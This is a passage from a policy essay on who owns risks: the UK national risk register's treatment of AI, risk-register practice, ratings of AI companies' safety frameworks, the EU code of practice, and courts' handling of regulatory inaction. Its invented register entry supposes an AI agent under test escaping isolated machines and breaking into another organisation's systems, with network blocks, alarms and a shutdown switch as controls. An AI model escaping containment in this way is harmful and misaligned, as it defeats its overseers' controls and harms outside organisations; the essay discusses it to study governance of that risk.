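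A stricter duty might help more. Parliament could require the government to consider a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk, as Hallett wanted. But officials can also follow detailed instructions badly, as the American sector agencies did when they all submitted AI assessments without the most important measurements. Anyone could read in Britain's register that flu might kill 750,000 people and every other new disease no more than 100, but nobody had to question those figures. Britain could have used somebody outside the health department whose job was to ask why they differed so much.

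The assessment has improved since then. The UK Government reports that its approach to pandemics now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread. The guide to the 2026 register gives a pandemic from an unknown pathogen a 5% to 25% chance of happening within five years and rates its impact in the highest category. But planners still use a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, which is the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. For the pandemic, they assume that up to half the population falls ill, as in the old flu scenario, though the guide warns that the real share could be higher or lower.

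Officials have tried a broader approach with AI. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers possible futures for policymakers to test their plans against. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) says they range from slower-than-expected progress to a take-off that brings rapid growth, widespread job losses and "severe risks". *AI Scenarios 2030* carries a notice that it is not a statement of policy, so no department has to prepare for any of the five.

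### The Lords ask for a chief risk officer

In December 2021 a House of Lords committee on risk assessment and risk planning recommended an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, under a new government chief risk officer, to bring more challenge into the system. The committee also thought that the classified assessment did not look far enough ahead and that the government was too secretive about it.

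In its 2022 response, the government did not commit to creating either the office or the post. That December, it announced a head of resilience within the Cabinet Office and an annual statement to Parliament. It has also partly addressed the committee's other complaints. Officials now look five years ahead instead of two when assessing accidents and natural hazards, and panels of outside experts with independent chairs review their work.

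The annual statement at least gives Parliament a regular occasion to ask questions. But a minister decides what goes into it, and MPs can hardly ask about a risk that neither they nor the minister has thought of. A chief risk officer could have looked for such risks, though the benefit would have depended on whether she could publish findings that a department disliked.

### AI on the British lists

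AI first appeared in the National Risk Register in 2023. That edition left out chronic risks, which are long-term problems that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. The Cabinet Office said this made the register more usable for emergency planners. Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that AI was "barely mentioned" and that ministers didn't know what to do about it, Tech Monitor reported. He wanted a sub-committee of the National Security Council to track the risk.

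Three years later, Jones was the minister who presented the 2026 register to Parliament. It contains 95 risks, counting eight linked scenarios. The new entries include interference in elections, cyber attacks on water supplies and a widespread computer failure like the one of July 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* notes that some of the new cyber scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties. None of the new entries the guide describes is about loss of control. The guide discusses AI mostly as something that worsens other dangers, for example by making cyber attacks faster and easier to launch.

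For AI itself, the guide refers readers to the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, a separate document from July 2025 that covers 26 long-term risks. Its entry on AI concentrates on frontier models and covers biased decisions, job losses, fraud, disinformation, cyber attacks and the design of biological weapons. The entry does not mention loss of control or name a department responsible for AI. It lists some measures against the risk, such as the work of the AI Security Institute, but according to the document's introduction, such examples may not represent current policy. The government plans a new edition before the end of this Parliament, which could last until 2029.

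Job losses can reasonably be treated as a chronic risk because they would probably build up over years, but loss of control could happen much faster. If an AI system spread through hospital networks over a weekend and its operators could not shut it down, this would meet the guide's definition of an acute risk, a sudden event that needs an emergency response. The time limits also fit badly. Officials look only two years ahead for malicious threats, because those change quickly, and five years ahead for everything else. A dangerous AI system could change as quickly as terrorists' methods, even if nobody intended harm.

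In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next national register would include loss of control. The minister, Jarvis (2026), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the science and technology department already had it in a separate register of AI risks. He did not promise to add it to the national one. So the government had found and recorded this risk. But when the same department had to explain how ministries were coordinating their preparations for it, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, listed research by the AI Security Institute and up to £27 million of funding for outside projects, and named no coordinating mechanism.

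That autumn Narayan promised that Britain would be better prepared for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro that the announcement contained no timetable, no new regulatory power and no obligation on AI developers.

The way Britain compiles its national assessment makes this kind of gap more likely. Experts can suggest a new risk, but the lead department for each risk also works out how likely and how harmful it is. A department that offers to assess a new danger is therefore volunteering to take responsibility for it, with the extra work and the blame if things go wrong. For chronic risks such as AI, the guide requires the owners of all the other risks to show how AI might make theirs worse. This requirement has the same weakness as the list of lead departments, since every owner can meet it fully without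 asking how to stop the AI system itself.

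## Does writing an owner's name in a risk register change anything?

Britain's national assessment covers risks to the whole country, while most large organisations keep a risk register that lists the likelihood, impact, controls and owner of each of their own risks. Whoever keeps a register starts with the risks and has to find an owner for each, whereas a bank drawing up its map of responsibilities starts with its managers and records what each is in charge of.

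### What an entry contains

The usual vocabulary comes from ISO 31000, an international standard on risk management. The 2018 edition defines a risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and a control as a measure that maintains or modifies a risk. Risk owners are people with both the accountability and the authority to manage a risk. By this definition, someone who must answer for a risk but lacks the authority to manage it isn't its owner.

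British civil servants work from the UK government's *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, updated in June 2025, which sets out the steps for preparing a risk register entry. Officials describe what might happen, then score its likelihood and consequences using the same criteria across the organisation. They compare the result with how much risk the organisation is willing to take, known as its risk appetite. They can then stop the activity, make the event less likely, limit the damage, share the risk through a contract, or knowingly accept it. If they act, they should record the actions, the people accountable for approving and carrying them out, the resources, the early warning signs and the dates. The board should also agree in advance what would bring a problem to its attention quickly.

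Many organisations score likelihood and impact from one to five and multiply the two. They often do this twice, first as if there were no controls and then with the controls in place, to show how much depends on them. The multiplication is crude because it gives a score of five both to a catastrophe that will almost certainly never happen (one times five) and to a trivial nuisance that happens every week (five times one). The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such grids can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. For rare disasters, it is safer to base the owner's required seniority on the impact score alone.

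The UK government makes the Orange Book's main principles mandatory, and a department that doesn't follow one must explain why in the statement published with its annual accounts. But the guidance on plans and triggers is only advisory. According to govukdiff (2026), a website that tracks changes to official pages, officials deleted four supplementary guides in July 2026, including the one on reporting risks, because they were out of date.

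### Owning a risk and owning a control

A serious risk usually has several controls, and different people look after them. A chemical works might rely on a pressure valve, an alarm and a fire crew to manage the risk of an explosion. The engineer who owns the valve is responsible for whether it opens at the right pressure. The works manager, who owns the risk, is responsible for whether the valve, the alarm and the crew are enough together. Even if all three work as designed, the risk could still be too high, perhaps because the works now stores twice as much gas. Hull's drains had many control owners, but nobody owned the risk of a flood.

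A risk owner therefore needs authority over the control owners, or a quick way to reach someone who has it. The UK government aims to place responsibility with those best able to control a risk, but sometimes nobody in the organisation can control it. In its project delivery guidance, the government accepts that the official in charge may have no power over external events, but says the official should still consider them when planning and justifying the work. For example, an owner who can't prevent an earthquake can still refuse to build on a fault line.

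### The same entry, owned and unowned

Suppose an AI company tests agents that write and run their own code. It keeps them on machines with no internet connection, but an agent might find a way out. The middle column of this table shows an invented register entry for this risk with a real owner, and the right-hand column shows the same entry with an owner in name only.

| Field | Real owner | Owner in name only |
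|---|---|---|
| Risk | An agent under test escapes its isolated machines and breaks into another organisation's systems. We may be unable to stop it, and that organisation may lose data. | Loss of control, leading to reputational damage. |
| Score without controls | Likelihood 4, impact 5: total 20 | Likelihood 4, impact 5: total 20 |
| Controls and their owners | Network block, tested weekly (head of infrastructure). Alarm on outgoing connections, staffed at all hours (head of security). Switch that shuts down every test machine within five minutes, drilled monthly (data centre manager). | Robust safeguards (safety team). |
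| Score with controls | Likelihood 2, impact 5: total 10. Evidence: last three drills and an outside test in September. | Likelihood 2, impact 5: total 10 |
| Highest score we accept | 5. The chief executive has accepted the excess in writing until 31 March. | Low appetite for safety risks. |
| Further action | An outside firm tries to break the isolation by 31 January. Budget: £400,000. | Continue to monitor. |
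| Risk owner | Joan Pryce, head of research. She decides which tests run and can stop any of them. | Martin Webb, head of policy. |
| Checked by | Head of internal audit, who reports to the board. | Martin Webb |
| Next review | 1 December, and before testing any more capable model. | Quarterly |
| Trigger for escalation | Any unapproved outgoing connection, or a shutdown drill longer than five minutes. All tests stop. Pryce tells the chief executive within an hour and the board's risk committee within a day. | Escalate as appropriate. |

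The two versions have identical scores and no blank fields, so an auditor who only checked that the form was complete would pass both. The difference appears when, at two o'clock one Sunday morning, a test machine connects to a server that nobody recognises.

In the company with a real owner, the engineer on duty shuts down the tests because the entry makes any unapproved connection a trigger. Pryce wakes the chief executive, and testing doesn't resume until the committee agrees. In the other company, the engineer can't tell whether one odd connection makes it "appropriate" to escalate, so he emails the safety team, which works on weekdays. On Monday Webb asks the head of research to pause the tests, but she has a launch in nine days. Although Webb has been the named owner for a year and will be the first person the inquiry calls, he has no power to insist on a pause.

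The chief executive accepted the risk in writing, although it is still twice the company's own limit. It would be tempting instead to lower the likelihood score until the risk appeared to fall within the limit. In cyber security, if a risk owner wants to accept a risk above the organisation's tolerance, the UK government expects departments to have a process that assigns the risk to a named individual and clearly documents the decision.

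### Did named owners in government act?

The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits British government spending for Parliament, has examined several risks that already had owners. Its 2021 report, *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic*, covered the best known of these, pandemic flu, which the health department owned and which was at the top of the national list of risks. Yet the government had never explicitly agreed how much risk it would accept from an event like Covid-19, so nobody had a standard for judging whether the preparations were good enough.

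Officials had also left known problems unsolved. In 2016 they tested their plans in an exercise called Cygnus, which produced 22 detailed lessons. By June 2020, three months into the first lockdown, they had fully dealt with only eight. One reason was a shortage of staff. The NAO found that the Cabinet Office had put 56 of the 94 staff in its emergencies secretariat to work on the risk of leaving the European Union without a deal. That may have been a sensible choice, but whoever owned the pandemic risk in the health department could hardly have prevented it.

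Cyber security has even clearer owners. The most senior official in each department is accountable for its cyber defences, just as for its spending. In *Government cyber resilience* (2025), the NAO reported that independent assessors examined 58 critical IT systems and found significant gaps, including low standards in several basic controls. Departments were also running at least 228 outdated systems and had no fully funded plan to fix about half of them. One in three cyber security jobs was vacant or filled by a temporary worker.

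These reports can't settle whether naming an owner helps. The NAO had no similar group of unowned risks to compare against, and auditors tend to look where they expect trouble. The reports do show that a known owner can leave a known weakness unfixed for years when money or staff are short. They also show the value of outside checking. Assessors examined the 58 systems under a scheme introduced in 2023. Before that, departments had largely assessed themselves.

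### Whom does a register protect?

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) that organisations increasingly manage the wrong risks. A surgeon's primary risk is that the patient dies, and her secondary risk is that people blame her for it. Power thought that experts become preoccupied with the secondary risk as society demands more accountability from them, keeping records that will look good later and avoiding honest judgements that could turn out to be wrong. In *The Risk Management of Nothing* (2009), written after the banks failed, he argued that their elaborate systems had produced a reassuring trail of documents but failed to show how much the banks depended on one another.

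This is blame avoidance with more formal paperwork, and the official definitions allow it. If risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, harm to the public counts only when the organisation has made preventing it an objective. The UK government defines a principal risk, the kind that boards should watch most closely, as one that can seriously affect "the performance or reputation of the organisation". Webb's entry would fit this definition, although it doesn't mention the people whose data the agent might steal.

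There are two good replies. First, the same guidance also gives government a role in protecting the public and commits it to openness about risks, so a department that thinks only of its reputation is misusing the register. Second, the records can count against the people who wrote them. If Pryce ignores three failed drills, an investigator will be able to see from the register exactly when she knew, whereas without a register she could say that nobody told her.

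The second reply depends on someone outside the organisation reading the register. A company that writes, scores and reviews its own entries and shows them to nobody has a strong incentive to produce the kind of entries Power describes. Power wanted to keep accountability but have organisations tolerate reasonable mistakes, so that experts would admit what they did not know. This would suit frontier AI, where honest scores would often have wide margins of error, but a company may be reluctant to admit such uncertainty if its regulator or rivals might read the scores.

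### What AI companies have promised

AI companies don't publish their risk registers, but several publish safety frameworks, in which they explain how they will deal with the most severe risks from their models. SaferAI, a non-profit based in France, scores these frameworks. One of its criteria is that the company has clearly defined an owner for every key risk it tracks. The framework should ideally specify who owns each risk, and at a minimum show that the company has designated responsible executives.

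In SaferAI's scores from mid-2025, published by the Future of Life Institute, xAI got 75% for this criterion, Anthropic 25%, OpenAI and Meta 10%, and Google DeepMind 0%. But xAI scored only 23% on risk governance overall, against 48% for Anthropic and 38% for OpenAI. xAI received nothing for a management risk committee, an executive risk officer, a board committee overseeing risk, people able to challenge management, or a system for reporting risks to the board.

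Part of the explanation is that risk ownership counts for only a sixteenth of the governance score, so xAI's 75% added less than five points. The rest is that xAI had promised on paper to name owners but had described almost nobody who would check on them. Naming an owner is easier than the other things on SaferAI's list, since a company can do it in an afternoon without hiring anyone or giving up any control.

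In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026), the same organisation later compared twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 51% overall and 75% on governance, where the median was 20%. Companies could therefore improve their governance a great deal by adopting practices their peers already use.

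Microsoft now led on risk owners with 75%, because it delegates authority over risks to designated senior executives. Anthropic and NVIDIA scored 50% and Amazon 25%. OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and four smaller developers scored 10% or less.

xAI fell to 25%. In the version of its framework that the researchers quote, the company promises to "integrate the approach of designating risk owners". They object that this sounds like an intention, and that xAI doesn't specify which roles are responsible for which risks. Its earlier score probably reflected a draft that was more definite about naming an owner for each area, such as cyber attacks and loss of control. (A summary table in the study still gives xAI 75%, but the detailed reasoning supports the lower figure.)

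The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. SaferAI wants this officer to make sure that risk management works but not to own the risks, so that she isn't checking her own decisions. Only Anthropic came close, with a Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees the company's safety policy. But this officer also approves decisions to train and release models, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was meant to make those decisions or challenge them. Seven of the twelve companies scored nothing for internal audit.

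The most worrying result for unclaimed risks is that no company scored above 10% for looking for unknown risks before releasing a model. Most frameworks cover a few familiar categories, such as cyber attacks and biological weapons, so a new kind of danger would have no entry and therefore no owner. The first version of OpenAI's framework described a team assigned to finding new categories of risk, but OpenAI later left this out. Companies were also poorly prepared for loss of control, which some of them do list. The median score for measures against it was 6%, and companies mostly offered plans for research.

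These scores are based on what companies have published, and practice may be better or worse. A company could have an excellent internal register that it doesn't publish, or make a promise and ignore it, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without the safety report that its framework had led people to expect. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people might score the same passage differently. Their organisation also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall, though G42 scored zero for risk owners.

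Companies can also rewrite the documents whenever they like. Google DeepMind's framework used to name the three internal councils that governed it, but a later version replaced them with an "appropriate governance function", so readers can no longer tell which body would have to answer for a decision. In February 2026 Anthropic issued a third version of its policy, which removed its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic for explaining the change at length, but they had scored the previous version, so Anthropic's 50% for risk owners may no longer hold.

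### The European code of practice

The European Union asks for more than a name. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Commitment 8, in the chapter on safety and security, covers what the code calls systemic risks, which are large-scale harms from the most capable models. Companies that sign must divide four responsibilities among their boards, executives, operational teams and auditors:

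- overseeing how the company assesses and reduces these risks;
- owning the risks, which includes managing the response to serious incidents;
- supporting and monitoring the owners' work;
- giving the board, or another independent body, assurance that the arrangements are adequate.

The code also describes one arrangement that is sure to meet the requirement. A board committee oversees the risks. The executives who run research and product development own them and delegate parts of them to project managers. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the owners and must not run any of that core business. Someone such as the head of internal audit provides assurance. Under this scheme, a risk belongs to whoever runs the activity that creates it, so Pryce would qualify as an owner and Webb would not.

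Companies must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the work. On paper, this makes Commitment 8 stronger than most of the companies' own frameworks on three of the five tests (the owner, the power and means, and the checking). It is also somewhat better on scope, because companies must look for systemic risks beyond the four that the code specifies, which are loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

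The European Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains Commitment 8. Meta had refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act, but it has not accepted the code's way of dividing responsibility.

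The public may learn little from any of this. Mistral, which signed the code, was one of six companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework but had not done so when Stelling and colleagues checked. Under the code, a company must send its framework to the EU's AI Office but has to publish a summary only where this is necessary for dealing with the risks. Officials in Brussels can therefore ask who owns each risk and whether that person can stop a test, but outsiders may not be able to.

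Like a bank's map of responsibilities, each company's register covers only its own risks. If agents from three companies together brought down a payment system, and each agent had behaved acceptably by itself, all three companies might have well-kept registers with no entry for what happened.

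## Can a government be held liable, or ordered to act, when it fails to regulate?

A regulator may have power over a risk that appears in no company's register. Regulatory inaction is a public body's failure to make, apply or enforce rules against a risk when it could. People who suffer from this inaction can sue for damages or ask a judge to order the body to act, and in most of Europe they can complain that the state has violated their human rights. Legislators can also decide in advance what will happen if the regulator does nothing.

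### Damages for failing to protect people

English judges rarely make a public body pay for harm it failed to prevent. In *Stovin v Wise* (1996), a car pulled out of a junction in Norfolk and seriously injured a motorcyclist. A bank of earth on railway land had blocked the driver's view. The county council knew about earlier accidents at the junction and had the power to order the bank's removal. It had raised the problem with British Rail, received no reply and let the matter drop. The trial judge held the council 30% responsible, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by three to two that the council owed the motorcyclist nothing.

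Lord Hoffmann, writing for the majority, set two minimum conditions for turning a power to act into a duty to compensate. The failure to use the power must have been irrational, and there must be exceptional grounds for believing that Parliament meant victims to be compensated. In *Gorringe v Calderdale* (2004), a driver came over the crest of a hill in Yorkshire, braked hard and skidded into a bus. The council had once painted "SLOW" on the road there but had not repainted it after it disappeared. The Lords unanimously rejected her claim, and Hoffmann now found it hard to imagine that even an irrational failure to help would be enough to create a duty to compensate.

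The most recent leading case, the UK Supreme Court's *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), also involved a road accident. A driver called Kendall skidded on black ice, tried to flag down traffic to warn other motorists, and phoned the police. Officers put up a warning sign while they cleared the debris, then took it away when they left. Soon afterwards another car lost control on the same ice and hit a Mr Tindall, who died. His widow argued that the police had made matters worse, because Kendall stopped warning people once they arrived. But Kendall had not told the police call handler about his warnings, according to *Unforeseeably Making Matters Worse*, a case note. The judges decided that the officers had no reason to know about the warnings and had left the road no more dangerous than they found it. The case summary treats protecting someone from injury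 as conferring a benefit, and in general nobody is liable in negligence for failing to confer one.

39 Essex Chambers' *Case Summary* (2024) lists exceptions for a defendant who has special control over the source of the danger, who stops someone else from dealing with it, or who has assumed responsibility for protecting the victim. A body that has never dealt with a risk usually falls under none of these. Suppose a council learns that a cliff it doesn't own may collapse onto some houses. If it promises the residents that it will watch the cliff and warn them, it may have assumed responsibility for their safety, but if it does nothing, it probably owes them nothing. The law of negligence therefore gives a cautious council another reason not to claim the risk.

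In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the federal government for its employees' carelessness, but exempts "discretionary functions". In *Berkovitz v United States* (1988), the family of a baby who had caught polio from an oral vaccine sued over the government's decisions to license the vaccine and approve the batch. The Supreme Court set out a two-step test. A judge first checks whether a statute, regulation or policy specified exactly what the official had to do. If it did, the official had no discretion, and the government can be liable if he disobeyed. If he had a choice, the government is immune if the choice was of a kind that involves public policy, such as weighing safety against cost. The family claimed that officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the rules required, so their case could go ahead.

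*United States v Gaubert* (1991) made the second step very hard for claimants. Thomas Gaubert, the largest shareholder in a failed Texas savings bank, sought $100 million from the government, claiming that regulators had carelessly involved themselves in running it. The Supreme Court ruled that the exemption covers day-to-day decisions as well as high-level planning. When the rules leave a choice to officials, judges must presume that the officials made it on policy grounds, whether or not anyone considered policy. An agency is therefore nearly immune if it leaves everything to its staff's judgement, but it can lose in court if it gives them precise instructions and they ignore them.

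The European Union's top court made a similar distinction in a case about a failed bank in Düsseldorf, where Peter Paul and two other depositors lost money in 1997. Germany had been late in setting up a deposit guarantee scheme required by an EU directive, so a German court ordered the state to pay them the 20,000 ecu (the forerunner of the euro) that the scheme would have covered. They also claimed the rest of their losses from the state, arguing that the bank's supervisors had been negligent. German law barred this claim because supervisors act only in the public interest, not for individual depositors. In 2004 the EU court held that Germany was free to have such a law, because the banking directives gave depositors no right to competent supervision. The state therefore had to pay for missing the directive's deadline, but not for years of allegedly poor supervision.

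In all three systems, a claimant has the strongest case when the law left officials no choice about what to do. The law usually gives officials no such precise instruction about a risk that no institution claims.

### Asking a judge to make an agency act

A court order can be more useful than damages because it may come before the harm. The Administrative Procedure Act lets American judges "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed", but the Supreme Court read this power narrowly in *Norton v Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). The Bureau of Land Management had a legal duty to keep certain land in Utah fit for preservation as wilderness, and campaigners complained that it was letting off-road vehicles ruin the land. The justices unanimously refused to intervene, holding that a judge can compel an agency only to take a discrete action that the law requires. A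 duty to publish a rule on off-road vehicles by 1 June would qualify, but a duty to keep the land fit for preservation does not, because the judge would have to supervise the agency's daily work to enforce it.

An agency also has wide freedom not to enforce rules it already has. In *Heckler v Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs for lethal injections, a use it had never approved, and the agency declined. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce, since an agency has limited staff and must choose which violations to pursue. Congress can override the presumption by writing enforcement guidelines into the statute. The justices also left open whether courts could review a policy so extreme that it amounts to abandoning the agency's responsibilities, but claimants have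 rarely succeeded with that argument.

A refusal to make new rules is easier to challenge, and *Massachusetts v EPA* (2007) is the best example of judges making a regulator take up a risk. In 1999 a group of private organisations asked EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003, arguing that the Clean Air Act gave it no authority over climate change and that, even if it did, regulating at that time would be unwise. Its reasons included uncertainty about the science and the danger of interfering with the president's negotiations with other countries.

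The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act, and it rejected EPA's other reasons. EPA had to decide whether the gases endangered the public, or give a reason connected to that question for not deciding. This is close to the comply-or-explain duty on British financial regulators, except that a judge checks the explanation. The majority accepted uncertainty as a valid reason only if it was so profound that EPA couldn't form a reasoned judgement, and EPA would have to say so. The majority also dismissed the argument that American cars contributed too little to the problem to matter, since agencies generally deal with large problems a step at a time.

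The ruling did not order EPA to limit emissions, but the statute requires EPA to regulate a pollutant once it has made an endangerment finding, as the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* explains. EPA made that finding for vehicles in December 2009 and issued its first standards in 2010. Although the petitioners won, the process took more than ten years from the first request.

British judges have gone further when the law set a numerical limit and a deadline. EU law required member states to reduce nitrogen dioxide in the air below a fixed limit by 2010. ClientEarth, an environmental law group, sued the UK government, and in 2015 the Supreme Court ordered it to write new plans by the end of that year. The High Court found the resulting plan inadequate in 2016 and found fault with its replacement in 2018. The judges could reject each plan, but they depended on the same ministry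 to write the next one.

### What happened to the American climate finding?

The law firm Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) calls the 2009 endangerment finding, which EPA withdrew in February 2026, the direct result of *Massachusetts v EPA*. By the time the repeal took effect in April, states, health and environmental groups and some industry groups had asked the federal appeals court in Washington to overturn it, according to E&E News' *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*.

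The repeal remains in force while those cases continue. Young people bringing one of them asked the same court to suspend the repeal in the meantime, but the judges refused on 5 October (Lotshaw, 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*). That refusal doesn't decide whether the repeal is lawful.

EPA has been more cautious about power plants. On 17 September it repealed part of the 2024 limits on their carbon emissions, mainly on grounds of cost and technical feasibility. National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026) points out that judges could therefore rule on the repeal without deciding whether EPA has any authority over the climate. The same day, EPA proposed to withdraw the 2015 findings behind the remaining power plant rules, using reasoning from the vehicle decision.

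EPA's reason for the repeal may matter more in the end than the repeal itself, because it is about what the Clean Air Act allows. Since 2024, American judges have interpreted statutes without deferring to agencies. A later administration could have reexamined the science if EPA had argued only that the science had changed. But if the Supreme Court agrees with EPA's reading of the Act, a later administration couldn't restore the vehicle finding unless Congress passed a new law.

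### The state's duty to protect life

A government that is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights cannot defend itself against a claim by showing that a different department was responsible for the risk. In April 1993 methane exploded at a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul, burying nearby slum houses and killing 39 people, including nine members of Maşallah Öneryıldız's family. Experts had warned of such an explosion two years earlier. The district mayor had asked a judge to close the tip, but the city council had opposed him. Afterwards a Turkish court gave two mayors suspended fines worth less than €10 each.

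In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life because the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate danger to people living near a rubbish tip and had not taken the necessary measures. The court also held that a state must have laws and officials capable of deterring threats to life. For dangerous industrial activities, public or private, this amounts to a duty to regulate licensing, operation, safety and supervision. Turkey pointed out that the families had built their houses illegally, but the authorities had tolerated the settlement for years and collected council tax from it.

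This approach makes the state as a whole answerable, so it covers risks that no single institution claims. But it does so only after someone has proved that the authorities knew, or ought to have known, about the danger, which is much easier when there is a warning letter on file than when nobody investigated.

*Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v Switzerland* (2024) extended the duty to a risk with causes all over the world. An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women complained that their government was doing too little about climate change, which exposed them to dangerous heatwaves. The judges found, by 16 votes to one, that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life because it had not set an overall limit on its future emissions, such as a carbon budget, and had missed its earlier targets. The association could bring the case, but four individual women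 could not, because the judges did not think climate change had affected any of them severely enough.

Switzerland couldn't defend itself by arguing that its emissions were too small to make a difference. The judges required only that reasonable measures had a real prospect of reducing the harm, not proof that the women would have been safe if Switzerland had acted. Their reasoning is the opposite of the EPA's argument in 2026 that regulating would be futile.

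Enforcement is much weaker. A committee of European governments supervises compliance, but it can't pass Swiss laws. Both chambers of the Swiss parliament voted in June 2024 for declarations that the country was already doing enough, and the government took the same view in August.

*Cannavacciuolo and others v Italy* (2025) dealt with uncertainty about the harm. For decades, criminal gangs and private businesses had dumped, buried and burned waste in part of Campania, the region around Naples, where about 2.9 million people live. Italy argued that the residents who brought the case had not proved that the pollution caused their illnesses. The judges ruled that they did not have to, because they had lived for a long time in places that the authorities themselves had identified as polluted, and the risk to life there was serious, genuine and possible to ascertain. The state still had to protect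 people when the exact effect on any one person's health was uncertain, and it had to investigate the pollution and its effects on their health.

The European Court of Human Rights gave Italy two years to draw up a strategy, create an independent body to monitor it, and set up a public source of information. This order was unusually detailed, as the court normally leaves the remedy to the state. But the judgment is a limited precedent for new risks, because nobody doubted that toxic waste had been dumped or that it can kill, and Italian officials had known about the problem since the late 1980s. A claimant who feared a kind of accident that had never happened would have a harder case.

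In July 2025, the International Court of Justice, which deals with disputes between states, gave an opinion on climate change at the UN General Assembly's request. All the judges agreed that states must act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. This means making serious efforts, so a government doesn't breach its duty every time a company under its authority causes damage. But it may be responsible if it failed to pass the laws and rules needed to limit that company's emissions. The judges also said that a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to delay precautions against serious harm.

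The opinion is not binding, although national judges may cite it. A state seeking compensation would still need the other state to consent to the court's jurisdiction, and would have to show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the other state's failure and its own losses. These are large obstacles when nearly 200 countries have contributed to the damage.

### Deadlines with something behind them

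Claimants who go to court have to show that an authority acted wrongly or failed to do something it should have done. Legislators can avoid much of this argument by setting a deadline. If a statute requires an agency to issue a rule by 1 June and there is no rule on 2 June, the agency has failed to take a discrete action that the law requires, and under the wilderness decision a judge can order it to finish the rule.

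Judges usually respond to a missed deadline by setting a new one, so a deadline alone can be weak. A 1985 study by the Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute found that EPA had met only about 14% of the deadlines Congress had set for it. Dreid (2026), in *DC Circ. To Decide If EPA Needs Stricter Incineration Rules*, reported that in November 2026 an appeals court was considering a claim that EPA had refused for 25 years to set standards for all types of incinerators.

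Congress adopted a stronger measure in the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984, when many of its members distrusted EPA. The law required EPA to decide how companies must treat each type of hazardous waste before burying it, with deadlines between November 1986 and May 1990. If EPA had set no treatment standard for a waste by the final deadline, nobody could bury that waste. This is a hammer provision, a strict statutory rule that takes effect automatically if the regulator misses its deadline.

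A hammer changes who benefits from delay. For example, a firm might plate car bumpers with chrome and send drums of toxic sludge to a landfill. Under an ordinary deadline, the firm saves money every month that EPA is late, so its trade association has good reason to demand another study. Under the 1984 law, the firm would have nowhere to put the sludge after May 1990 unless EPA published a standard, so the same association would urge EPA to hurry. EPA's staff could also tell the White House that holding up the rule would close factories.

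EPA finished all five main sets of land disposal rules on time, usually within a day of the deadline. This record is much better than the earlier 14%, but the comparison is rough because the five rules came from a single programme that had the attention of Congress, while the 14% covers hundreds of tasks, some with impossible timetables. EPA also left many wastes out of two of the five sets. Until 1990, these wastes fell under a "soft hammer", which let companies keep using landfills if they certified that they had no practical way to treat the waste. EPA could also postpone a ban where the country had too little treatment capacity.

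A statutory "hammer", a rule that takes effect automatically if an agency misses a deadline, works less well when it depends on the agency's help. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 required EPA to set limits on toxic air pollution from a long list of industries. If EPA was more than 18 months late, every large plant in the industry had to apply to its state for its own limit. EPA missed the final deadline, in November 2000, for dozens of industries. Shortly before the plants had to apply, it split the application into two parts and gave them two more years to complete the second. Environmentalists sued, and EPA agreed to a shorter timetable. The ban on burying waste, another hammer, was harder to avoid because it required no forms.

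Statutory hammers, which impose a penalty automatically if a regulator misses a deadline, require no proof of negligence and can take effect before an accident happens. However, legislators have to know about a risk before they can set a deadline for it, and they must be willing to harm an industry if the regulator does nothing. They also have to choose a penalty that people believe they would let take effect. If a ban would close every hospital in the country, everyone would expect Congress to repeal it at the last minute, so the regulator could miss the deadline without consequence.

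### Could an official go to prison?

Britain is close to creating a crime that would apply to some officials who fail to prevent deaths. The Public Office (Accountability) Bill is better known as the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 disaster at a Sheffield football stadium that killed 97 people and that police wrongly blamed on the fans. The bill would create two new offences to replace misconduct in public office, a centuries-old offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

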